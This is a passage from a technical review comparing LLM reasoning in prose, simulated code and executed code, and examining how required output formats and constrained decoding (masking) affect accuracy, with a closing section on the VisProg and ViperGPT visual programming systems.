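The two language-based routes have little room to differ where both score close to zero, which could make the overall tie look more meaningful than it is. Arithmetic is the best check because the models got nearly half of the problems right, and simulated code led there by only about a point. The 6-point lead in binary search comes from a single task with 35 problems.

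The ten tasks at zero are odd because they include sorting, which takes one line of Python, yet the executed route failed every time. At least one of the six models could almost certainly sort a list, so the programs may have returned their answers in a form the test didn't accept. These tasks lower every average but don't affect the point differences between routes.

NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, have no known method that stays fast as they grow. The six tasks of this kind account for more than half of Python's overall advantage. The programs could call outside libraries, including PuLP, which passes optimisation problems to a ready-made solver. When a program does that, a model can't simulate the solver's steps because they aren't in the code. Some of the 31 points may therefore come from the libraries more than from faithfully running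 what the model wrote.

Tong and colleagues also required JSON in all three routes. This applied the same requirement to each route, but it meant that their prose wasn't freeform. If requiring JSON hampers prose more than code, it could have hidden an advantage of prose.

Most of the six models were small or already old in 2026. An appendix reports a check on two stronger ones, using 350 problems:

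| Model | Prose | Simulated | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 149 of 350 (42.6%) | 145 of 350 (41.4%) | 175 of 324 (54.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 174 of 330 (52.7%) | 116 of 158 (73.4%) | 107 of 138 (77.5%) |

GPT-5.4 shows the main pattern with a smaller gap. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are hard to use because the percentages apparently leave out responses that the scoring software couldn't read, which were far more common when the model wrote code. If its correct answers are divided by all 350 problems, the scores become 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, with prose first and Python last. But this calculation counts every unreadable response as a reasoning failure, while the published percentages may cover only the easier problems. This evidence doesn't settle whether code helps the strongest models when nothing runs it.

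### How well models simulate code

The simulated route depends on how well models can trace code, a skill that has improved quickly. *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several Llama models on small synthetic programs. The better models could follow a few dozen simple additions and assignments, but accuracy dropped sharply once loops were nested three or more deep. They could trace the standard Fibonacci program, but often failed on a slight variant that computes a different sequence, apparently because they took it for the standard program and stopped tracing it.

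Newer models do much better on short programs, though not all of them reliably. CRUXEval asks models to predict the output of 800 short Python functions. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) kept the functions and changed the inputs. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 79.6%, and it got every changed input right for only 56.1% of the functions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy stayed at 99.4%, and it got every changed input right for 97.2% of the functions. The study used each model's default settings, so the two may have differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

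GPT-5.6 Sol predicts a program's output much more accurately when it reasons at length. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) reports tests on 400 cases, mostly from programming contests, with a shorter and a longer run of each program. One of the longer runs repeats a loop 1,002 times before printing 251502. With long reasoning, the model predicted the output of 93.0% of the shorter runs and 77.0% of the longer ones. With minimal reasoning, it predicted 46.2% and 32.9%. The longer runs also involved different numbers and took different branches, so length alone may not explain the drop. When asked for the values of certain variables partway through a loop, the model was right 65.5% of the time with long reasoning. On a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, the best result was 6 correct answers out of 120.

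Training helps too. The same work cites an experiment in which Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter model on records of running Python programs. The model's accuracy on CRUXEval rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on a test of practical software repairs barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that even models trained to simulate execution remain weak at large multiplications and logarithms.

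On short runs, a strong model that reasons at length now needs an interpreter much less than the six models in the three-route experiment did. This narrows the gap between simulated and executed code, but it does not directly affect the gap between simulated code and prose, because a model that can follow 30 table cells in a program can probably also follow them in a paragraph.

### When Python can run only part of the program

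Some programs can't run without a model's help. Suppose a program must count the fruits in a list containing an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. It can loop over the objects and add up the quantities, but it needs a function such as `is_fruit`, which is hard to write. In *Chain of Code*, Python tries each line in turn. When it fails on `is_fruit("violin")`, a language model supplies the value `False`. The system stores that value among the program's variables, and Python continues, reaching a total of 7.

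The main tests used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard and the school math problems of GSM8K. Some tests removed one executor or the other.

| What executes the trace | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no program | 72% | 63% |
| Python, with the model filling in | 84% | 71% |
| Python only | 48% | 71% |
| The model only, writing down each value | 63% | 45% |
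| The model only, giving just the answer | 57% | 22% |

Only the fourth row tests whether thinking in code improves reasoning, and there code did worse than prose on both sets. The 84% that people sometimes cite as evidence of an improvement does not test this. On GSM8K, letting the model write down its intermediate values doubled its accuracy, so PAL's ablation exaggerated the harm of removing Python. Even so, simulated code stayed 18 points behind prose.

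The full method also divides the work between the model and Python, most clearly in a task about the order of adjectives. English speakers say "small square grey Japanese cloth shoe" and not "small grey square cloth Japanese shoe". The program numbers the types of adjective, with size 2, shape 4, colour 5, origin 6 and material 7. The model labels each adjective, giving 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 for the first phrase and 2, 5, 4, 7, 6 for the second, and Python checks which list is in ascending order. The combination scored 98%, against 64% for chain of thought, 62% for the model simulating the whole program and 0% for Python alone.

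Part of that success is due to the people who wrote the prompt. The same program works for every question in this task, so their worked examples already contained the ranking of adjectives. When the examples came from other tasks, the method's overall lead over chain of thought shrank from 12 points to 6, and with a version of Google's PaLM 2 both methods scored 47%. With GPT-4 and examples from the same task, the method scored 91% and chain of thought 88%.

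Weir, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reason via Program Generation, Emulation, and Search*, trained Llama 2 models to write programs with undefined functions and then simulate them from start to finish, without a Python interpreter. Both model sizes beat the comparison models on 8 of 9 tasks, including commonsense questions and the addition of long numbers. But for each task they also searched for the best program using up to 1,000 solved examples. With only 10 examples, the smaller model did worse on both sets of commonsense questions than a version trained on ordinary instructions, scoring 42.3% against 46.8% on one of them, so the search may explain more of the improvement than the use of code does.

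### Rewriting the question as code

The best evidence that unexecuted code can help comes from questions about rules. Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024), in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, had a model rewrite a question and its background text as a program, with the original sentences kept as comments. A rule about a bereavement grant might become:

```python
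# Your husband has died. You were 57 at the time.
husband_has_died = True
your_age = 57
# You can claim if your husband has died and you were under 60.
if husband_has_died and your_age < 60:
    can_claim = True
```

No interpreter runs the code. The model receives it in place of the original text, then reasons and answers in ordinary prose. The researchers compared code with plain text on five test sets, using GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B. Models scored higher with code in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The largest gain was for GPT-3.5 on the hardest part of BoardgameQA, a set of puzzles with conflicting rules, where its F1 score rose from 27.8 to 50.3. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. On ShARC, which asks whether official rules apply to someone, GPT-3.5 scored 8 points lower with code.

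Puerto and colleagues then looked for the cause, using GPT-3.5 and a separate set of questions. They turned the programs back into plain sentences that kept each variable and condition. They also replaced the code with irrelevant code but kept the comments. The last two columns below show the score for code minus the drops they report.

| Questions | Plain text | Code | Code turned back into prose | Irrelevant code |
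|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA, 1 step | 53.2 | 68.6 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| BoardgameQA, 2 steps | 33.7 | 55.9 | 50.5 | 46.7 |
| BoardgameQA, 3 steps | 31.5 | 47.6 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| ConditionalQA | 56.5 | 57.6 | 52.9 | 54.2 |

They conclude that code syntax itself contributes, because scores fell without it. On BoardgameQA, though, the prose version kept at least three-quarters of the gain. Most of the benefit there seems to come from laying out the facts and conditions one by one, which prose can do too. The rest is hard to distinguish from chance, since they ran each of these variations only once and the plain-text scores on the two harder sets varied by more than 10 points between runs.

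Even with irrelevant code, GPT-3.5 scored higher on BoardgameQA than it did with plain text. One possible reason is that it answered "not enough information" too often with plain text, so almost any change that made it give a definite answer would have raised the score. More worked examples also narrowed the gap between text and code. Removing the comments lowered the score by up to 16.7 points, so the code was useful as a supplement to the original text but a poor replacement for it.

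The researchers think code helps a model keep track of facts. They interrupted GPT-3.5 after each sentence of its reasoning and asked about the key facts in the question. When its final answer was right on ConditionalQA, it got 71% of these checks wrong with plain text and 4% wrong with code. The 71% may overstate how much the model had lost track of, since a model missing that many facts would struggle to answer correctly. The researchers also asked whether a statement was true when the model used text, but asked for the value of a named variable when it used code, which may be easier.

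### Whether the task or the model explains the disagreement

The task probably explains more. In the three-route experiment, the hard part is mostly carrying out many exact operations, and code doesn't help a model with those until something runs it. In BoardgameQA, the hard part is finding the two or three rules that apply. *Chain of Code* reports the same split within a single model. When text-davinci-003 simulated its programs, writing down each value, it beat chain of thought by 33 points at working out when someone could have been somewhere, and by 13 points at putting objects in order from a few clues. In multi-step arithmetic it scored 0%, against 48% for chain of thought. Across all 23 tasks, simulated code did better than chain of thought on 7 and worse on 16.

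The two studies also used code for different purposes. Puerto and colleagues used it to restate the question and left the reasoning in prose, while Tong and colleagues asked for the solution itself as code. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can benefit from a clearer question without reasoning any better in Python.

Still, the effect of writing a problem as code depends on the model. La Malfa and colleagues wrote the same problem as a story about two people exchanging goods and as a list of additions and subtractions in Python. GPT-3.5 did better with the code, and GPT-4 did better with the story. When prompted to simulate the program one instruction at a time and report its variables as it went, GPT-4 did better with the code than with the story.

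## JSON and other required formats: what they cost and why

Tong and colleagues required JSON in all three routes, which matters only if the requirement makes models reason worse. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether it does. The answer matters to developers because software that calls a language model usually needs the reply in a fixed format.

### The dispute of 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, Last Letter (joining the last letters of four names) and Shuffled Objects (tracking objects through a series of swaps). One classification task was to choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases. The models answered in free prose, in JSON because the prompt asked for it, and in JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but not particular fields. The JSON had one field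 for the reasoning and one for the answer. Claude 3 Haiku extracted the final answer from each response, so that odd punctuation would not be scored as a reasoning error.

Scores on the reasoning tasks usually fell as the format got stricter. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in prose and 49.3% when the prompt prescribed a JSON schema, even though nearly all of its JSON could be parsed. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON failed to parse, so parsing failures may account for much of the drop. On the classification tasks, models did about as well in JSON mode as in prose, and sometimes better. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduces mistakes in choosing one.

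Field order explains at least one of the losses. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so it could not use the reasoning to reach the answer.

In November 2024, Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of dottxt, a company that sells constrained-decoding software. Kurt's main objection was that the prose and JSON prompts were not equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B contained the instruction "must use the tool" but specified no tool, fields or format. The method of reading answers also mattered, since the same recorded prose responses scored 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude as the reader, and 61% with a few looser patterns.

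Kurt then reran Last Letter on Llama 3 8B, using the same prompt with and without constrained decoding.

| Output | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 65% | 68% |
| JSON | 73% | 77% |

The test has only 150 questions, so the 4-point gain for JSON comes from six of them. Kurt's grammar also accepted only four capital letters as the answer, which gives the model more information than a plain JSON format would.

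Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated the comparison and confirmed the result for Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-4o mini. On Shuffled Objects, with three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini scored 92.7% in prose, 69.5% in JSON through OpenAI's function calling, and 65.9% in JSON under an enforced schema. Most of the loss therefore occurred even without constrained decoding. With no worked examples, the model scored 95.1% in prose and 89.8% under the enforced schema.

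### What masking does to the probabilities

After constrained decoding sets the forbidden tokens to zero, a step called masking, it scales up the other probabilities until they sum to 1. If s is the text so far and p(t | s) is the model's probability for the next token t, the masked probability is

q(t | s) = p(t | s) / Z(s) if the grammar allows t after s, and 0 otherwise

where Z(s) is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose a model has finished its working on the bakery problem and is about to write the answer, which the grammar says must be a whole number. The probabilities here are invented, and Z is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75.

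| Next token | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| about | 0.25 | 0 |

The same mask can help or hurt, depending on which answers count as correct. If the software that reads the answer rejects "about 74 loaves", masking raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 80%. But if the software accepts that phrase, and the model would always have continued "about" with 74, then the model was already right 85% of the time and masking lowers this to 80%.

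Masking can also distort the model's choices among valid answers. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small grammar adapted from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A valid answer is either 00000 or a 1 followed by any four binary digits, so 16 of the 17 valid strings start with 1.

If a model picks each binary digit by tossing a fair coin, all 32 five-digit strings are equally likely. The grammar in this example allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If a developer let the model write freely and discarded the invalid strings, each valid one would turn up 1/17 of the time. Masking, which blocks illegal digits at each step, instead produces 00000 half the time and each of the other valid strings 1/32 of the time. This happens because both digits are legal at the first step, so the model starts with 0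 half the time, and the grammar then forces it to write only zeros.

The problem is that the mask tests whether a token can lead to a valid answer, ignoring how likely the model is to reach one. The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by c, the chance that the model would finish with a valid answer if it continued freely from there:

q*(t | s) ∝ p(t | s) · c(s, t)

In the example, c is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The opening digits 0 and 1 get weights of 1/32 and 1/2, a ratio of 1 to 16, so the probability of 00000 returns to 1/17.

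Park and colleagues call this goal grammar-aligned decoding. Calculating c exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, which is infeasible for a real model, so they estimate it by sampling many answers and learning from the dead ends. Özgü and colleagues train a small predictor of c on 1,000 free completions for each grammar. The fuller versions of their method bring the output four to five times closer to the target than masking does, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The predictor adds at most a quarter to the running time, whereas repeated sampling can take 20 times as long.

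The distortion also appears in a real model. When Park and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time, but only 30% of the time with the five-digit grammar enforced. The rate fell because the model often started with 0, and the grammar then prevented the string from ending in 1.

A distorted distribution doesn't always lower accuracy. If the right answer in the coin-toss example were 00000, masking would raise its chance from 1/32 to 1/2. The chance of a right answer of 10110 would stay at 1/32, the same as when the model writes freely. Discarding invalid strings and trying again would raise that chance to 1/17.

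### Grammars with no room for working

Some grammars do more damage because they leave the model no tokens in which to reason. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) analyses this mathematically. A language model passes its text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work per token. If the grammar allows just "yes" or "no", the model has to do all of that work while producing a single token.

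A language model limited to a one-token answer may be unable to tell whether one can drive from A to B on a large map of one-way streets. The route may have thousands of turns, and each depends on the ones before it. Banerjee and colleagues build on an earlier proof that a single step of a language model can do only what a circuit of fixed depth can do. These computations form a class called TC⁰. The street problem is among the hardest in a class called NL, which complexity theorists widely believe to be larger than TC⁰. If it is, no model limited to a one-token answer can solve the problem for maps of every size. The same argument covers any grammar with a finite list of permitted outputs.

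With room for working, the limit disappears in principle. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, some language model can imitate it by writing one token per step. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend a grammar G to

G_a → R G

where R is the reasoning and G is the original answer format. Their system, CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker such as `<<`, applies the grammar until the closing marker `>>`, and then lets it write freely again.

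Nine open models were tested on a version of GSM-Symbolic in which letters or names replace the numbers and the answer is a formula. These are the averages over all nine.

| | Free answer | Masked answer |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning requested | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| Reasoning first | 31.6% | 36.7% |

Masking didn't lower the average in either row. The average is about 3 points lower for masked answers without reasoning than for free answers with it, and someone who compared only those two cells might attribute the drop to the mask instead of the missing reasoning. In the bottom row, the share of valid formulas rose from 89% to 94%, about as much as accuracy did, so much of CRANE's gain may come from repaired syntax. In one answer that CRANE repaired, the model had reasoned correctly about the cost of hiring a vehicle but then used a nonexistent quantity in its formula.

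The theorem doesn't cover most JSON used in practice. A schema with a text field for reasoning permits infinitely many outputs, and the authors leave such grammars as an open question. But if the answer field comes first, the model has to answer before it does any reasoning, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did on Last Letter.

### The Format Tax

A schema that puts reasoning first could still lower performance, and Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured by how much in *The Format Tax*. They tested ten models on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX formats that all placed reasoning before the answer. To find where any loss came from, they compared freeform output, a prompt that requested the format, and the same prompt with masking.

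For the six open models, the format instruction lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of those 39, the effect was already present with the instruction alone.

The table averages over tasks, formats and several versions of the prompt. Both of the last two columns compare with freeform output.

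| Model | Freeform | Format instruction | Instruction and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
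| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The last four models are closed, meaning their makers don't publish the weights. In the three newer ones, the format instruction did not reduce performance on average. Nobody outside the companies knows why, though training on structured output is an obvious possible explanation. Four inexpensive models from three companies are too few to support conclusions about closed models in general.

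Masking can do serious harm in particular cases, as the −15.9 for GPT-5.4 nano shows. That model did about as well in JSON as in free prose, but when it had to use XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and stopped. GPT-5 nano didn't have this problem with the same prompt. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 nano to produce structured output using JSON and that the skill didn't carry over to other formats.

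It is less clear why asking for JSON should hurt reasoning. The best clue is the change in response length. About 71% of the formatted responses were shorter than their freeform counterparts, typically by 162 tokens. Questions that a model got right in prose were most likely to go wrong in the required format when the response length changed most, in either direction. Many of the models apparently respond to a form with fields as they would to a request for brevity. But some answers would have changed anyway, because the models sampled at random and answered each question once.

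The format helped in a few cases. On the logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 nano gained 13.5 points when asked for JSON. Olmo 3.1 32B also gained, but it had guessed in 16% of its freeform responses, and the required reasoning field prevented that. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its freeform answers by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues, whereas JSON made it reason first.

Writing also got worse when Lee and colleagues asked for essays and other open-ended texts in LaTeX. Another model scored these lower than the freeform versions, by 6.8 points for Qwen3 32B. Removing the markup before scoring didn't change the gap much, so the LaTeX commands alone don't explain it.

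### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Lee and colleagues found two remedies. One is to let the model answer freely and then ask it, in a second call, to format its answer. This improved accuracy significantly over formatted answers from a single call in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it in 2. The other is to switch on the model's thinking section, which helped in 43 combinations and hurt in 11. Thinking helped even though the prompt still mentioned the format, so the wording of the prompt can't be harmful in itself. The model has to be able to finish its working before it starts filling in fields. Thinking didn't solve the problem on the writing tasks, where it sometimes widened the gap.

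The second call may do more than change the format. Averaged over the open models and the three reasoning tasks, the two-call answers were about 2 points more accurate than the freeform answers they came from. Reformatting alone can't correct a wrong answer, so the model must have fixed or completed some answers on the second pass, or made them easier to mark. Part of the accuracy that the second call appears to recover therefore probably comes from giving the model another chance to work on its answer.

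The two-call method also uses roughly twice as many tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids this by keeping everything in one response. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the software enforces the format. CRANE does much the same with its markers.

### The case for masking

In October 2026 the same group at Télécom Paris and Nokia, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argued that masking does not harm accuracy at all under a fair comparison. They hold the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning fixed, and look only at the final answer. Let Y be the correct answer, written as T tokens, and let Z₁ to Z_T be the shares of probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at each step along the way to Y. Multiplying the masking formula over all the steps gives

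P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

No share can be greater than 1, so dividing by the shares can't make the probability smaller. In the bakery example, one step has Z = 0.75, so the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

The proof assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer. If the grammar allowed only whole numbers and the answer were 2.5, masking would reduce the chance of success to zero. Masking raises that chance only if the model also gave some probability to a forbidden token on the way to the correct answer, since otherwise every Z is 1 and masking changes nothing.

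Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes only the layout, such as a JSON object with an answer field that can hold any text. A validity constraint also requires the answer to fit what is known from the question, for example that it must have exactly four letters. A reasoning constraint restricts the steps used to reach the answer. The proof does not cover this third kind, because a rule about reasoning can exclude good steps as easily as bad ones.

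The tests covered ten open models from four families, with an eleventh used to extract answers in the two-call method. The table below shows the results for JSON on GSM8K. "Readable" is the share of unmasked responses that were acceptable JSON, and the next-to-last column is the unmasked accuracy divided by that share. The masked runs used format and validity constraints together.

| Model | Readable | Unmasked accuracy | Accuracy if readable | Masked accuracy |
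|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 0.0% | – | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.7% | 42.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 56.7% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.2% | 91.2% | 92.9% | 91.9% |

Masking appears to add 30 points to Llama's accuracy and 34 to Qwen3 8B's by making more of their answers readable. There is little sign that it improved their reasoning, since without masking both models were already right about as often when their JSON was readable. This estimate could be off if the readable responses happened to be to easier questions.

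Validity constraints helped more on Last Letter. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely before giving a JSON answer, it scored 53.6% both without masking and with a format constraint. Requiring exactly four letters raised the score to 71.0%. In one response, a model correctly listed the last letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the constraint made it write "oyaa". In other cases, the constraint only changed "h e n e" to "hene" or, on GSM8K, 28.00 to 28. A more lenient grader would have accepted those answers without the change, so the gain includes both corrected mistakes and formatting changes.

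As a reasoning constraint, Nguyen and colleagues made the models begin with "Let's think step by step". On the 2026 AIME, Qwen3.5 27B rose from 81.9% to 84.3%, while Qwen3.5 4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. Scores on this small test vary by several points between runs, so neither change is very reliable.

Reasoning inside JSON could still be much worse than reasoning outside it. With format and validity constraints in both cases, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% on Last Letter when it reasoned in a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. Kurt got 77% from the same model on the same kind of question, also with reasoning in a JSON field. Kurt's prompt included a worked example in JSON, and the prompt in this test didn't. This suggests that the prompt matters far more than the JSON format. Larger models were less sensitive. Qwen3.5 27B scored 93.3% inside JSON and 95.7% outside it.

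### Why the two 2026 studies disagree about masking

Lee and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues agree that the prompt and the requested format account for most of the loss. Lee and colleagues report that masking lowers scores by 1.6 points, while Nguyen and colleagues say it can only help. Most of this disagreement comes from how the two groups mark answers.

Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it isn't in the required format, even when a person could read it easily. They reject correct JSON if the model wraps it in a Markdown code block or puts it after reasoning in prose. Lee and colleagues try to recover every answer. When the JSON doesn't parse, they search the text for the answer, and in mathematics a language model judges whether it matches the correct one. Using this judge alone reduced the apparent loss on MATH-500 from 10.1 points to 6.6.

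In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, masking raised the share of valid responses from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If they had counted every invalid response as wrong, masking would have raised accuracy by about 19 points, from 32% (0.557 × 57.3) to 51% (0.922 × 55.7). This rough calculation assumes that valid and invalid responses had correct answers equally often.

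Strict marking also makes Nguyen and colleagues' result hard to avoid in their JSON runs, because it counts invalid responses as wrong. Most of those runs used greedy decoding, where masking changes only invalid responses and so can't lower the score.

The other difference is what the mask covers. The proof takes the reasoning as given and masks only the answer. Lee and colleagues mask the whole response, so a forced opening brace can change everything the model writes afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues also mask the whole response when they test reasoning inside JSON, so the proof doesn't apply to those tests.

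One of their own results suggests how strict scoring can hide a loss from masking. On Last Letter, Qwen3 1.7B wrote an average of 192 tokens when asked for JSON without masking, and none of its answers counted as correct. With masking, it averaged 73 tokens and scored 9.8%, which counts as a gain. But the same model scored 54.2% when the prompt let it reason freely before giving a JSON answer. If the 192-token responses were mostly sound reasoning with the JSON in the wrong place, more tolerant scoring would have shown a large loss from masking.

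Whether strict or tolerant marking is right depends on how the output will be used. A person can ignore a stray code block, but if it stops a payment system from parsing the JSON it requires, even a correct answer is useless. Tolerant marking is better for judging whether a format damages reasoning, because it doesn't count a misplaced brace as a reasoning error.

### Masking when the output is a program

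Strict marking is more natural for programs, because an interpreter can't run an approximately valid one. Banerjee and colleagues tested a similar case, in which models translated 203 reasoning problems into formal logic for a theorem prover to check. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.0% when it reasoned and wrote its formulas freely, and only 57% of those formulas were valid. It scored 39.4% with the grammar enforced throughout, though this grammar still let it reason in comments. CRANE, which enforced the grammar only on the formulas, reached 46.3%.

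However, programs make it easier to break the assumption that the grammar permits the correct answer. This is legal TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types:

```typescript
function total(price: number): number {
  return addTax(price);
}
function addTax(price: number): number {
  return price * 1.2;
}
```

The first function uses `addTax` before the program defines it. The type checker tested in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) doesn't support this, so it blocks the name on the second line. The model then has to continue with something it assigned a low probability, and sometimes it rambles until it runs out of time or tokens. Qwen 2.5 32B passed all the tests for 82.3% of one set of programming problems without masking and 72.3% with it.

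When Biagiola and colleagues instead used a syntax checker that accepted every legal program, masking raised the share of working programs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Whether masking helps with code therefore depends a great deal on how much of the language the checker covers.

### JSON wraps reasoning, and a program carries it

The 3.9 points for the format instruction and the 1.6 for masking can't be used to estimate the effect of writing a program, because reasoning in JSON is still ordinary prose between quotation marks. A reasoning field could contain the whole prose solution to the bakery problem unchanged, and it could just as easily contain nonsense. If a model does worse with JSON, the wrapping has interfered, for example by leading it to write less. If it does better, as on some of the logic puzzles, the fields have probably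 prompted it to do work it could also have done in prose.

Unlike a request for prose inside JSON, a Python requirement affects the solution steps themselves, because every line except a comment has to define a value, choose between cases or carry out some other operation. It can also change the method, as when a model had Python try every pair in the AIME question about a + b + ab. Asking for a prose solution in JSON doesn't give the model a new method.

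Requiring a program might still hurt performance the way requiring JSON does, if a request for code makes a model plan less before it starts. But a program can also help in a way that JSON can't, because an interpreter can do part of the work. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their results to code, where the rules of the format help determine whether the answer is correct. The three-route experiment is more relevant, since it compares prose with code that the model itself executes.

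## VisProg and ViperGPT: answering questions about images with programs

VisProg and ViperGPT popularized programs that call vision modules, like the one that compared loaves on two shelves. VisProg was published in November 2022, the same month as PAL, and ViperGPT in March 2023. Each system scored higher than the vision-language model inside it on at least one test, which appears to be evidence that code helps with reasoning about images.

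### How VisProg writes and runs a program

VisProg uses GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that takes only text, to write its programs. In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) prompted it with questions or instructions, each paired with a short program they had written by hand. As in PAL, the model then writes a program in the same style for a new question. It does this without receiving the image.

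The programs use a simple notation that resembles Python. For the question "What colour is the lamp to the left of the sofa?", a program could look like this:

```
BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='sofa')
IMAGE0=CropLeft(image=IMAGE, bbox=BOX0)
ANSWER0=Vqa(image=IMAGE0, question='What colour is the lamp?')
RESULT=ANSWER0
```

`Loc` is an object detector that returns a box around the sofa. `CropLeft` is ordinary image-processing code that keeps only the part of the picture to the left of that box. `Vqa` passes this part to ViLT, a small vision-language model, with a simpler question than the original. VisProg's interpreter runs the lines in order and stores each result under the name at the start of the line, so that later lines can use it.

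VisProg has 20 such modules, including a face detector and an image generator. To label the characters of a television show in a photograph, a program can detect the faces, have GPT-3 list the characters, and match names to faces. The interpreter also saves a picture of each step's input and output, so a user can look for the step that failed.

### ViperGPT's Python interface

Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, replaced the special notation with ordinary Python. Their prompt describes a programming interface, which is a list of functions with their inputs, their outputs and a few examples of their use. It leaves out the code behind the functions. Codex, the model that PAL also used, reads this description and the question and writes a program. These are some of the functions it can call:

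| Function | What it returns | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | A crop of the picture around each matching object | GLIP, an object detector |
| `verify_property` | Whether an object has a property, such as being blue | X-VLM, which matches images with text |
| `simple_query` | A short answer to a question about a crop | BLIP-2, a vision-language model |
| `compute_depth` | The median depth of a region | MiDaS, a depth estimator |
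| `llm_query` | An answer to a question in text | GPT-3 |

The program can also use everything that Python already offers, such as sorting, loops and division.

### One program, line by line

Suppose the question is whether there is a dog to the left of the woman. This program follows the pattern of an example in ViperGPT's prompt:

```python
def answer(image):
    picture = ImagePatch(image)
    women = picture.find("woman")
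    if len(women) == 0:
        return picture.simple_query("Is a dog left of the woman?")
    dogs = picture.find("dog")
    for dog in dogs:
        if dog.horizontal_center < women[0].horizontal_center:
            return "yes"
    return "no"
```

The first line inside the function turns the image into an object that the other functions can work on. The next line runs the detector and stores a list of women with their positions. If the list is empty, the program sends the whole question to BLIP-2. Otherwise, it finds the dogs and compares each dog's horizontal position with that of the first woman in the list, where a smaller number means farther left. The program answers "yes" if at least one dog is farther left than that woman.

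Suppose the woman is at pixel 600 and the dog at pixel 400. Since 400 is less than 600, the program correctly returns "yes". But if the detector also finds a woman in the background at pixel 250 and lists her first, the program compares 400 with 250 and returns "no", even though every line has run correctly. Someone looking at the photograph would probably know which woman the question referred to, but Codex wrote the program before any model had processed the image.

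A missed detection can cause the same problem. If the detector misses the woman, the program can still get an answer from BLIP-2. If it misses the dog, the loop has nothing to compare and the program returns "no", treating the failed detection as proof that there was no dog.

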